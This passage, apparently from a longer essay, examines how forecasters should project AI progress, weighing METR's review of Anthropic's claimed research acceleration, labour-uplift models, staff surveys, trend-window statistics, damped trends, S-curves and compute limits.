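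That argument for AI as the cause depends on ruling out other explanations. It rules out a single breakthrough fairly well, because one in October 2025 shouldn't keep raising the growth rate a year later. It is less convincing against a series of separate breakthroughs, which could come from a larger research budget. To tell whether AI or a larger budget was the cause, a forecaster would want to know how fast spending on experiments and the number of researchers had grown. METR saw much of that information, but the public can't check its reasoning.

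Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, among other material, from the full report of about 100 pages. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

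His agreement adds only a little to the evidence, since METR had worked from Anthropic's data. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome news of rapid progress. But reaching a doubling brings extra safety commitments under Anthropic's own policy, so the company also had a reason to play the acceleration down. METR's independence gives its overall judgement a good deal of weight, but the public evidence supports the faster rate much better than it supports the 80% share.

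METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would seriously hold back further progress within 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its final view. Its finding is a reason not to assume a sudden slowdown, but a much weaker reason to assume that progress will speed up further.

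### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic had published lower figures in its system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Zvi reports that Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 in the later card for Haiku 5.5.

| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card | Anthropic's models | At least 1.5 |
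| Haiku 5.5 system card | Anthropic's models | 1.7 |
| METR, November | Anthropic's models, including newer unreleased ones | 1.9 |
| METR, November | Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| The test on ECI records in the previous section | Public models up to June 2026 | 1.3 |

The rise from 1.5 to 1.9 doesn't show that progress sped up by that much between September and November. The estimates of Anthropic's rate share many models, and the later ones add a few results at the end of the series, where a new point moves the slope most. If Models 2 to 4 scored well partly by luck, the next estimate could easily fall.

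Anthropic's August risk report estimates the acceleration from leading indicators, which change before new models are finished. The public version put it below a factor of two. The private version was less certain, according to Brinsa's (2026) *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered an overall figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the indicators implied a factor of 1.97. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

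The difference between 1.97 and 2 hardly affects a forecast, but it mattered to Anthropic because its safety policy sets the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress at 2. Zinner reports that the trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed this threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from its current models.

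The announcement is partly a forecast, so a forecaster shouldn't count it as a second measurement that confirms METR's. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them. It also admitted in its 2 November filing that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. In its November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic promised to publish more about the overall trends soon, and McCandlish had also promised a report with the company's own analysis. A useful report would give the growth of compute, staff and algorithmic efficiency separately for each period, so that outsiders could test the causes as well as the speed.

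### Why the whole industry looks steadier

Epoch AI's index has risen at a nearly steady 14 points a year across all laboratories since September 2024. METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. If a forecaster's milestone counts no matter which company reaches it, a steady 1.4-fold speedup shortens her three years to about 26 months.

Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the gap. The first is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its growth since. In that case, the forecaster should trust the lower estimate. The second is that Anthropic tailors its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so the combined series describes real ability less well. If other companies' scores are inflated in this way, 1.9 may be closer to the real speed-up at Anthropic. New tests that no company has prepared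 for could help to decide between the explanations, because other companies' models should do worse on them than their old scores suggest if those models were tailored to benchmarks.

The gap could also come from one company catching up with another. In the invented example below, a rival starts at 150 and gains 14 points a year. A second company starts six points behind and gains points 1.9 times as fast.

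| Months later | Rival | Second company, if it slows on catching up | Second company, if the faster rate lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 144 | 144 |
| 6 | 157 | 157 | 157 |
| 12 | 164 | 164 | 171 |
| 18 | 171 | 171 | 184 |

For the first six months, you can't tell from the scores whether the second company will slow down. If its faster rate lasts, the best score from either company rises by 21 points in the first year. That is 1.5 times as fast as before, although the second company's own scores are rising 1.9 times as fast. A speedup of 1.4 times across all developers is therefore consistent with a real and lasting acceleration at one of them.

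Catching up probably doesn't explain all of Anthropic's growth over the year. If the AECI and the ECI have similar units, Anthropic gained on the old industry trend by about one point a month. It would have had to start 12 points, or ten months, behind to spend the whole year catching up. But outside estimates put Mythos Preview on the industry trend by April, and Tech Trenches reports that Amodei later claimed Anthropic had led by several months in the spring. Catching up could explain much of the growth from October to April, but growth after April needs another cause.

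The disagreement is largely due to Models 2 to 4, which the public index doesn't include. If they are as good as Anthropic's scores suggest, the public trend should steepen when Anthropic releases them or a rival matches them. If Anthropic's best models improved by 26.6 points a year, 1.9 times the industry's usual 14, from Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 in June, a model finished in mid-October would score about 172. At the usual rate, it would score about 167.

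A longer wait before release could hide most of that difference. If Anthropic published the October model in mid-January, the old trend would have reached 171 by then, so the new score would be only about one point above it. This assumes Fable 5 came out as soon as it was finished. If every model were delayed equally, the faster slope would still appear, but later. But the delays seem to be changing, since Anthropic has held back some newer models until it has better safeguards against misuse.

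Data on other companies' unreleased models would also help identify the cause. If the cause is AI assistance, companies with AI as good as Anthropic's should see a similar acceleration. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has called on other companies to publish their perplexity figures too. Perplexity covers only pretraining, but if every company's figures changed at about the same level of AI ability, it would be hard to explain the change as one company catching up.

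### How faster researchers become faster progress

AI can double what researchers get done without doubling the rate of progress. Cotra gives two reasons. First, better models come partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms, and faster researchers speed up only the work on algorithms. Second, finding better algorithms also requires experiments, and researchers don't get more compute for experiments just because they work faster.

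Let $L$ be the labour uplift, meaning how many times faster researchers work with AI. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and the amount of compute stays on its old path, the algorithms improve $\sqrt{L}$ times as fast. Let $s$ be the share of the old progress that came from algorithms. Overall progress then speeds up by a factor of

$$k = (1-s) + s\sqrt{L}$$

If algorithms supplied half of the old progress, they must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double; if they supplied two thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough. These figures match Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3, and squaring them gives a labour uplift of about 6 to 9. Cotra widens the range for the speed-up in algorithms to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain, which gives an uplift of 4 to 9.

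| Labour uplift | Speed-up in algorithms | Overall, if algorithms supplied half | Overall, if they supplied two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.13 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.21 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 1.72 | 1.97 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.23 | 2.64 |

Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of about 1.6 times the labour productivity and about 1.2 times the progress fits this formula well. The table also shows how easily a forecaster could go wrong by treating uplift as the rate of progress. If researchers work three times as fast, the formula gives a speed-up of only 1.4 to 1.5, which shortens a three-year forecast to about two years. A forecaster who made this mistake might shorten it to one.

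The square root is an assumption about how well extra labour can replace experiments. If researchers already spend most of their time waiting for results, faster work helps less than the formula implies. If AI also helps them choose better experiments or get the same information from smaller ones, the speed-up could be larger than the formula implies. Nobody has measured the exponent well enough to convert an uplift into an exact speed-up.

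### What staff surveys and code can show

Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains than Greenblatt estimated. In a March 2026 survey of 130 employees, the median respondent said Mythos Preview quadrupled their output, according to The Decoder. Anthropic thought the true figure was a bit lower. In informal polls this autumn, users of the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was twice what staff had claimed for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

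Cotra notes that 12 is close to her own estimate of the uplift needed. She argues that several months of fast progress use up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more uplift than the original four to nine, perhaps about ten. The agreement is weaker than it looks because she says her figure could be much higher or lower, and METR considers the informal polls very weak evidence.

The dates don't match either, because the past year's growth in the AECI came from research that Anthropic did during that year and earlier, when staff were mostly using older models. The relevant uplift is therefore an average over many months, closer to the four or six that staff claimed for earlier models than to the 12 they claimed for the latest one. In the table, an uplift of four to six gives a speed-up of 1.5 to 2.0, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. That would fit METR's estimate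 if the staff were right, but if their true uplift was half what they reported, the speed-up would be 1.2 to 1.5.

In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised a survey of the company's staff. The survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and its wording may have influenced the answers. These flaws limit what the survey can show in either direction, so low answers wouldn't have shown that research was still going at its old pace. METR also objected that the report overlooked a substantial acceleration that could come before AI fully automated research.

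A broader survey by METR (2026), also from May, covered both the speed and the value of people's work. The median participant reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. Finishing a task much faster may add little to the value of someone's whole output, especially if the task wasn't important. Looking back, participants estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. They therefore expected this multiplier to grow by 25% in the next year, after it grew by more than half in the last one. Anthropic's polls suggest a much faster rise, from four to 12 in about seven months, though the questions and respondents were different.

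The amount of code shipped is a measure that doesn't depend on people's impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that each line was as useful and concise as before. Every standard economic model he tried gave this result, but others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

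Eight times as much code can produce much less than eight times as much research, but still more than twice as much. In a simple model, research output grows by a factor of $c^a$, where $c$ is the factor by which code increases and $a$ is the share of research that depends on coding, while other work stays the same. Eight times the code then gives twice the research if $a$ is a third, and 2.8 times the research if $a$ is half.

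The weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Anthropic said that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, and that code written by Claude in late 2025 was somewhat worse than code written by people. If half the new code was padding, useful code rose only fourfold and the uplift falls to between 1.6 and 2. By the earlier formula, overall progress was then only 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast. Code output is therefore evidence that progress sped up, but it can't by itself show that progress doubled.

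### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Even if AI caused most of the acceleration, progress won't necessarily keep speeding up. Better AI makes researchers faster, but each improvement also uses up an easy idea and leaves harder ones. The acceleration sustains itself only if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of finding new improvements.

Suppose each doubling in algorithmic efficiency needs 1.5 times as much research input as the one before. Staff numbers and experiment compute stay fixed, and research input grows with the square root of labour uplift, as before.

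| Growth in uplift during one doubling | Growth in research input | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.22 times | 22% longer |
| 2.25 times | 1.5 times | The same |
| 4 times | 2 times | 25% shorter |

Uplift has to grow by a factor of 2.25 just to keep the algorithms improving at a steady rate. If it grows by less, progress slows even though AI is helping more than before. A rise in uplift from one survey to the next therefore doesn't by itself mean that progress will accelerate.

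In practice, companies keep adding compute. If experiment compute doubles each time efficiency doubles, uplift needs to grow by only about 13% per doubling to keep the pace. Fast progress can then last for years without being self-sustaining, but it depends on growth in spending and would slow if investors or chip supplies limited that growth. A forecaster who attributes all of the progress to AI feedback will expect it to continue despite such a limit, when it might not.

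The two possibilities should look different in a company's records. If the feedback sustains itself, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency should take no longer than the last, even after allowing for growth in staff and compute. METR had access to Anthropic's data on efficiency, compute and staff, the right inputs for this test. It publicly concluded that there was a significant risk of progress speeding up further, because it had observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns, but it said it might have missed important bottlenecks.

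METR also heard that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant and made few fully autonomous contributions, though it saw signs that these would soon play a larger part. While people still direct the work and check the results, their time limits how much a better model can help, and therefore how strong the feedback can be. If that limit disappeared, uplift could rise faster than it has so far. A forecaster should therefore look for research that AI completes without a person's help, and give less weight to another rise in reported productivity.

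Anthropic's latest precautions may provide a small test of how much its newest model speeds up research. Tech Trenches reports that on 30 November Amodei announced the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Models 2 to 4 appeared roughly six weeks apart. At that pace, the newest model would be unavailable for such work about a third of the time, though researchers could still use the one before it. If the newest model speeds up research a lot, Anthropic should be able to see the difference when the 14 days end. Outsiders will learn from this only if the company publishes the results, and Tech Trenches points out that they cannot check whether it keeps to the rule.

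Amodei also said that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. A slower rise in the AECI next spring could therefore come from the delay rather than from weaker feedback. If the index keeps rising at the recent rate anyway, improvements in later stages of training must be making up the difference. That would be better evidence of a lasting cause than another unusually good model would be.

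## Projecting a recent rate over the next year

To forecast the next year, a forecaster has to decide how far back to look when estimating the current rate. METR's time horizons show how much that choice matters. In METR's January 2026 table, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, has a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. The projections below assume that this horizon keeps doubling at each of the three speeds METR estimated from different periods.

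| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Wait for a one-month horizon (167 working hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | 32 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 21 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours | 15 months |

A slower trend makes the projected date more sensitive to every other assumption. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* notes that requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date by a few months on the recent trend, but by about a year on the slower long-run trend.

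Early results were closest to the trend from the shortest window. For April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the 89-day trend projected a time horizon of about 15 hours and the 196-day trend less than nine. METR estimated Mythos's horizon at 16 hours or more. But that is an estimate for one model, with a wide error range, and METR's original tasks can't reliably measure horizons as long as 37 or 92 hours.

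### How long the window should be

A short window leaves out older data, so the estimate reflects a real change sooner. It also contains fewer models, so luck affects the estimate more. Forecasters often respond to a break in a trend by discarding all the data from before it. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) showed that this can make forecasts worse, even when the forecaster knows exactly when the break happened.

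Suppose an index changed speed two quarters ago, and the forecaster averages the gains from those two new quarters and some number of old ones. If a share $q$ of her $n$ quarters comes from before the break, the expected squared error of her estimated rate is

$$q^2\delta^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the quarterly rate and $\sigma$ is the random variation in each quarter's gain. Old quarters increase the first term, because they pull the estimate towards the old rate. They reduce the second, because luck averages out. The table gives the typical error in points a year when $\sigma$ is 1.5 points.

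| Data used | Rate rose from 14 to 18 | Rate rose from 14 to 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 new quarters | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 2 new and 2 old | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| 2 new and 6 old | 3.7 | 10.7 |

Including half a year of data from before the rate changed improves the estimate of the new rate if the rise was modest, but makes it much worse if the rate doubled. Pesaran and Timmermann found that old data help most when the change was small, when there are few new data, and when the new data are noisier than the old. METR's newest time horizons are its noisiest, which is a reason to keep some older models in the estimate.

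The forecaster rarely knows the date or size of a break, so Pesaran and Timmermann suggest two methods. She can test several windows on recent data and keep the one that would have forecast it best, which may work well after a large, obvious break. Or she can average the forecasts from several windows, which is likely to work better after a small one. Averaging METR's three trends gives 2.9 doublings in a year and a horizon of about 40 hours. This average gives recent models more weight, because all three windows include them. Both methods assume the trend doesn't change again during the forecast period.

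The 2024 acceleration was large enough to justify dropping most of the older data. The method that predicted best in Epoch AI's study does this by fitting two separate lines, one of which uses only data from reasoning models.

Another reason not to look back too far is that early gains in time horizon may have been easier than later ones. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, and their version predicted unseen results better. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take about two, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from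 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet still had a horizon of about 19 minutes in June 2024, so even the 89-day trend includes some of these easy doublings. A forecaster projecting from five hours to several days should rely mostly on models that had already passed half an hour. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially, and outside the range of the easy doublings they found that difficulty rose by a nearly constant amount with each doubling.

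### When a striking release prompts the forecast

Forecasters tend to re-examine a trend just after an unusually good release. Such a model probably got there partly through real improvement and partly through luck, and the luck won't carry over to the next model. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If both parts vary roughly like a bell curve, the share of a surprise that should last is

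$$\frac{V_{\text{real}}}{V_{\text{real}} + V_{\text{luck}}}$$

Here $V_{\text{real}}$ is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of models' true departures from the trend, and $V_{\text{luck}}$ is the variance of the errors in their scores.

Suppose a model beats an index's trend by six points, and score errors have a standard deviation of two points. If true departures from the trend have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the forecaster should expect $2.25/(2.25+4)$, or 36%, of the six points to last. That is about 2.2 points, or less than two months of progress at 14 points a year. If true departures have a standard deviation of three points, she should expect about 4.2 points to last, or about three and a half months of progress. She has to estimate both variances from all releases, because using only the ones that made headlines would lead her to overestimate how large true departures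 usually are.

A lucky final score causes a larger error when a forecaster projects a rate from it. If she has four releases spread evenly over six months and the last scores two points too high by luck, the fitted slope rises by 3.6 points a year. If she then starts her projection from that score, her forecast for a year later is 5.6 points too high, or almost five months of progress. With seven releases over twelve months, the same luck makes the forecast 3.3 points too high.

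The best protection against a lucky score is a second measurement that isn't affected by the same luck. After Mythos scored high on Anthropic's index, Todd used the index to predict the gain in its 80% time horizon. The actual gain, counted in doublings, was only about three quarters of that prediction. A forecaster should expect a shortfall of that size when she selects a model for its high score on one test and then looks at another.

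### How errors grow with distance

Other technologies have much longer records than AI for testing forecasts that extend a trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested forecasts of the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer. They assumed that the logarithm of each cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock with a permanent effect. Under these assumptions, a cost that falls unusually fast one year stays lower than it would otherwise have been, but isn't expected to fall faster than average the next year.

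If the forecaster looks $\tau$ years ahead using $m$ years of past changes, her error has two sources. One is the new shocks. Each has variance $K^2$, so $\tau$ years of them add $\tau K^2$. The other is her estimate of the average yearly change, which has a variance of $K^2/m$. That mistake repeats every year, so after $\tau$ years its variance is $\tau^2$ times as large. The total is

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

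For a forecast one year ahead, this is $2K^2$ with one year of data and about $1.17K^2$ with six. The table gives the square roots, which are the typical errors, in units of one year's shock.

| Years ahead | 1 year of data | 2 years of data | 6 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.1 |

A forecast one year ahead has errors about 30% larger when it uses one year of data instead of six. That is a modest increase to accept if the rate has really changed. Three years ahead, the errors are over 60% larger, so a short window is better suited to forecasting the next year than to the original three-year forecast. Under this model, extra releases within the same year don't improve the estimated rate, because it depends only on the first and last values.

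The formula treats $K$ as known. A single yearly change isn't enough to estimate how much yearly changes vary, so a forecaster with one year of data has to get $K$ from another source. If she estimates $K$ from the same data as the trend, the average squared error, measured in units of her estimated $K^2$, is larger by a factor of $(m-1)/(m-3)$. This factor applies only when there are more than three past changes.

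Farmer and Lafond tested this by making more than 6,000 forecasts from past dates, using only data from before each date. Each forecast used five past changes and looked up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with distance as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, apparently because good years tended to follow good years. Longer windows of past data gave better forecasts, up to 16 years, the longest window they examined closely. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or sharply enough to make long windows worse on average.

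That last result is an average over technologies, and doesn't justify ignoring a break as large as the one in 2024. The size of AI's yearly shocks is also uncertain. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies were less predictable, with a typical shock of about three quarters of the yearly improvement. For an index that rises 14 points a year, a typical shock would be more than 10 points. The ECI has been far steadier than that since September 2024, but two years may be too short to include a large shock.

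The permanent shocks in this model apply to real gains, while regression to the mean applies to luck. A company keeps a better training method, but a lucky score doesn't carry over to its next model. The forecaster should therefore subtract the likely luck from the latest result and start her projection from what is left, not from the old trend line.

### Fading the recent trend

Instead of extending a recent rate unchanged, a forecaster can make it fade. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, developed the standard method, known as the damped trend. If $\ell$ is the current level and $b$ the current gain per period, the forecast for $h$ periods ahead is

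$$\ell + (\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h)\,b$$

The damping parameter $\phi$ lies between 0 and 1. At 1, the trend continues as a straight line, and at 0 the forecaster expects no further change. She normally chooses the value that would have given the smallest errors in the past.

Suppose an index has risen by 14 points a year for a long time and now rises by 21. If $\phi$ is 0.9 per quarter, the index gains the following amounts.

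| What happens to the rate | Gain after one year | Gain after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 21 | 21 | 63 |
| Fades towards 14 | 19 | 53 |
| Fades towards zero | 16 | 34 |

Gardner and McKenzie tested their damped-trend method on 1,001 time series that other researchers had assembled for a forecasting competition. They hid the last observations of each series, forecast them, and compared the errors with those of a straight-line trend. The average error one step ahead was 8.3% with damping and 8.7% without. Eighteen steps ahead, it was 21.7% with damping and 24.8% without.

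The method also did well in a later competition with 3,003 series. When Gardner and McKenzie (2009) fitted it to those series in *Why the damped trend works*, the fitting procedure chose some damping in 70% or 84% of them, depending on how it set the starting values. According to Gardner (2015), *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, only one other method has ever beaten the damped trend in an empirical study, and that method projects half the slope of a straight line.

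This evidence is weaker for AI than the totals suggest. The 1,001 series covered subjects such as company sales, the wider economy and population. Many were monthly or quarterly, with erratic trends. In a subset of 111 series, most of the yearly ones had strong trends. The procedure damped only about a fifth of them, and damping did not improve the average yearly forecast. Gardner accepts that the method can underestimate growth when a trend is strong, and frontier AI scores have had a strong and fairly smooth trend since 2024.

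The competitions also tested forecasts in which growth fades towards zero. A forecaster who thinks AI has temporarily sped up would rather have growth fade towards the old rate, as in the middle row of the table. Gardner knows of no evidence for doing this. He points out that a lasting change at first looks like a short-term departure, so pulling the forecast back to the long-run trend can miss it.

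If AI speeds up its own development, a forecast that assumes the recent speed-up will fade could even get the direction of change wrong. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before. If the extra speed fades by a tenth each quarter, the coming year will bring 1.7 years of progress at the old rate. It will bring 1.9 years if the speed stays constant and 2.7 if the speed doubles smoothly over the year. Compounding therefore changes a one-year forecast much more than fading does, but forecasting competitions based on ordinary business series provide almost no evidence about how likely compounding is. They do support assuming that the part of a speed-up that came from one-off causes, such as a burst of hiring, will fade.

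### Whether progress is about to level off

Growth that looks exponential can be the first half of an S-curve, or sigmoid, which rises slowly, then quickly, then flattens out at a ceiling. Growth speeds up until the curve reaches half its ceiling, called the turning point, and then slows. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to the 50% time horizons of 15 record-setting models and placed the turning point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published.

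The best models METR had measured by mid-2025 had horizons of roughly one and a half to two hours on the tasks then in use, so a simple S-curve with a turning point in June implies a ceiling of only three or four hours. The newest model in the paper's data is GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from 19 November 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days later, and it exceeded that ceiling. By February, Opus 4.6 had reached at least three times the ceiling.

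Part of the problem was that Ge and colleagues fitted their curve by minimising errors in the horizon rather than in its logarithm. A ten-minute error then counts the same for a model with a two-second horizon as for one with a two-hour horizon, so the newest few models determine nearly the whole shape of the curve. Their curve fitted the existing data much more closely than METR's exponential did, but it had an extra parameter, and METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they didn't test their curves on new data.

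They also offer a better argument for a slowdown. Their second model multiplies a base model's ability by its reasoning ability, each of which follows an S-curve. As base ability flattens out, gains in reasoning keep the product looking exponential, until reasoning flattens out too and no new technology replaces it. The second model puts the turning point for base ability in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

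The second model has also done badly so far, though the test has been short. In April, Mythos was well above the long-run exponential the model was supposed to follow. GPT-6 Astra set an ECI record in September that was in line with the existing trend. In November, Kinniment and colleagues still found rapid improvement on work relevant to AI research, at least where software could check the results. A forecaster therefore shouldn't use this model's dates, though these results don't refute the broader claim that progress will slow without further breakthroughs.

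Early data can't fix a ceiling, for a mathematical reason. If $E$ is the exponential curve that growth would follow without a limit, and $C$ is the ceiling, an S-curve has the form

$$\frac{1}{h} = \frac{1}{E} + \frac{1}{C}$$

While $E$ is much smaller than $C$, the last term is tiny, so the horizon $h$ almost equals $E$, whatever the ceiling is. The table shows three systems that start near a one-hour horizon and initially double it every four months.

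| Months later | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 16 | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| 24 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 32 | 256 | 204 | 72 |

After 16 months, the lowest ceiling has cut the horizon by only 14%, and METR's uncertainty about a single model can be far larger than that. In this example, a ceiling ten times higher delays the turning point by just over 13 months. A forecaster who has only the early part of the curve can't tell these cases apart, so a good fit doesn't show whether there is a ceiling or how high it is. To argue for a slowdown next year, she needs to identify what will cause it.

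### Limits that could bind within a year

The supply of computing power is the most obvious example of a recent growth rate that may not continue. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, or about fivefold a year. That was possible partly because factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to new designs. Once the industry has used up that existing capacity, it can't get the same boost again.

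By spring 2026, Anthropic was short of computing capacity. Second Thoughts describes frequent outages and at least three occasions when botched attempts to save computing power made the company's coding tool worse. Such a shortage can slow research quickly, because customers and researchers compete for the same chips. But a company can also rent more capacity. SpaceX's AI division could not fully use one of its largest data centres and was handing it over to Anthropic.

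Chips and electricity are more likely to limit progress after next year than during it. Chip factories and large power connections usually take years to build, so most of the capacity for the coming year is already in operation or under construction. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* cites work by Epoch AI that suggests bottlenecks might slow the growth of compute around 2030.

Even a sharp slowdown in compute growth would have a limited effect within a year. The index described earlier gains 14 points a year, half of it from fourfold growth in training compute. If compute only doubles, the index gains 10.5 points, a loss of three months' progress. If compute doesn't grow at all, the index gains seven points, a loss of six months' progress. The losses would be larger if researchers also had less compute for experiments.

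METR saw no evidence that compute, data or algorithms would seriously hold Anthropic back within 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. In its notice about the redactions, METR says that much of the evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. The assessment also covered only Anthropic, and a wealthy company can outbid others when chips or power are scarce. The forecaster has good reason to leave a slowdown out of her central projection for a leading company, but she should still allow for one in the slower part of her range.

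Companies and governments could also slow progress on purpose. In September, Amodei called on the industry to do so, and Anthropic has since delayed its next pretraining run. A complete two-month stop delays progress by about two months, and a partial one delays it less, since researchers can keep working on methods. A forecaster should leave such delays out if she is assuming no deliberate slowdown. If she is predicting the actual calendar date of a milestone, she should add them as a separate possibility, because building them into the recent rate would make the technology itself appear to be slowing.

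### Blending the old rate and the new one

For her central projection, the forecaster can move part of the way from the old rate to the recent one:

$$r = r_{\text{old}} + w\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}), \qquad w = \frac{V}{V + s^2}$$

This is the formula for regression to the mean, applied to a rate instead of a score. $V$ is the average squared real change in the rate from one year to the next, and $s$ is the standard error of the measured change. Both are easiest to express as fractions of the old rate.

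The old rate should come from the period since the last well-established break, which for the ECI was in 2024. The ECI's history also gives a rough value for $V$. Between the end of 2021 and the end of 2025, the rate had one clear change, of 85%, so the average squared yearly change over those four years was $0.85^2/4$, or about 0.18.

| Evidence | Measured speed-up | $s$ | $w$ | Blended speed-up | Three-year wait becomes |
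|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public ECI records since October 2025 | 1.31 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 1.28 | 28 months |
| METR's estimate for Anthropic | 1.90 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 1.44 | 25 months |

The 0.14 is a rough estimate from the scatter of the ECI records. The 0.43 comes from treating METR's informal range of 1.3 to 3 as a 95% interval. METR's figure is much higher, but its uncertainty is large enough that the two blended rates end up fairly close.

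The rule assumes that the old rate is a fair guide to what would have happened without the change, and that future changes in the rate will be about as large as past ones. The estimate of $V$ comes from a single break. If AI research is entering a period of feedback, 0.18 is too low and the recent rate should get more weight. The rule also assumes that $s$ covers all the important errors. For the public ECI it probably doesn't, because that speed-up depends heavily on one low score, for GPT-5 Pro, so a weight of 0.9 is too high.

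The rule holds the blended rate constant. If the forecaster thinks one-off causes explain part of the speed-up, she can let that part fade. If she thinks the speed-up will compound, she should model that as a separate scenario with its own probability, because no $w$ between 0 and 1 gives a rate above the recent one.

The weight $w$ should change as new models arrive. If another year of results halves the error in METR's estimate and the measured speed-up is still 1.9, $w$ rises to about 0.8 and the blended speed-up to 1.7. Three years of progress at the old rate would then take 21 months.

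## How soon predicted AI milestones have arrived

Even a careful projection can be wrong in a consistent direction, and past forecasts let the forecaster check for this. For each one, she can divide the time that the milestone really took by the time that the forecast allowed:

$$R = \frac{\text{actual wait}}{\text{predicted wait}}$$

The ratio of actual to predicted time is 1 if a milestone arrives on time and 2 if it takes twice as long as predicted. If progress runs at a steady fraction of the forecast's pace, the ratio is one divided by that fraction. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. That gives a ratio of 1.54, which turns a one-year forecast into about 18 months. A pace of 75% turns it into 16 months.

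If a milestone hasn't arrived yet, the forecaster knows only the minimum value of its ratio. A one-year forecast still unfulfilled after 18 months has a ratio of at least 1.5. She should record it with that minimum, because leaving it out would make forecasters look better than they are.

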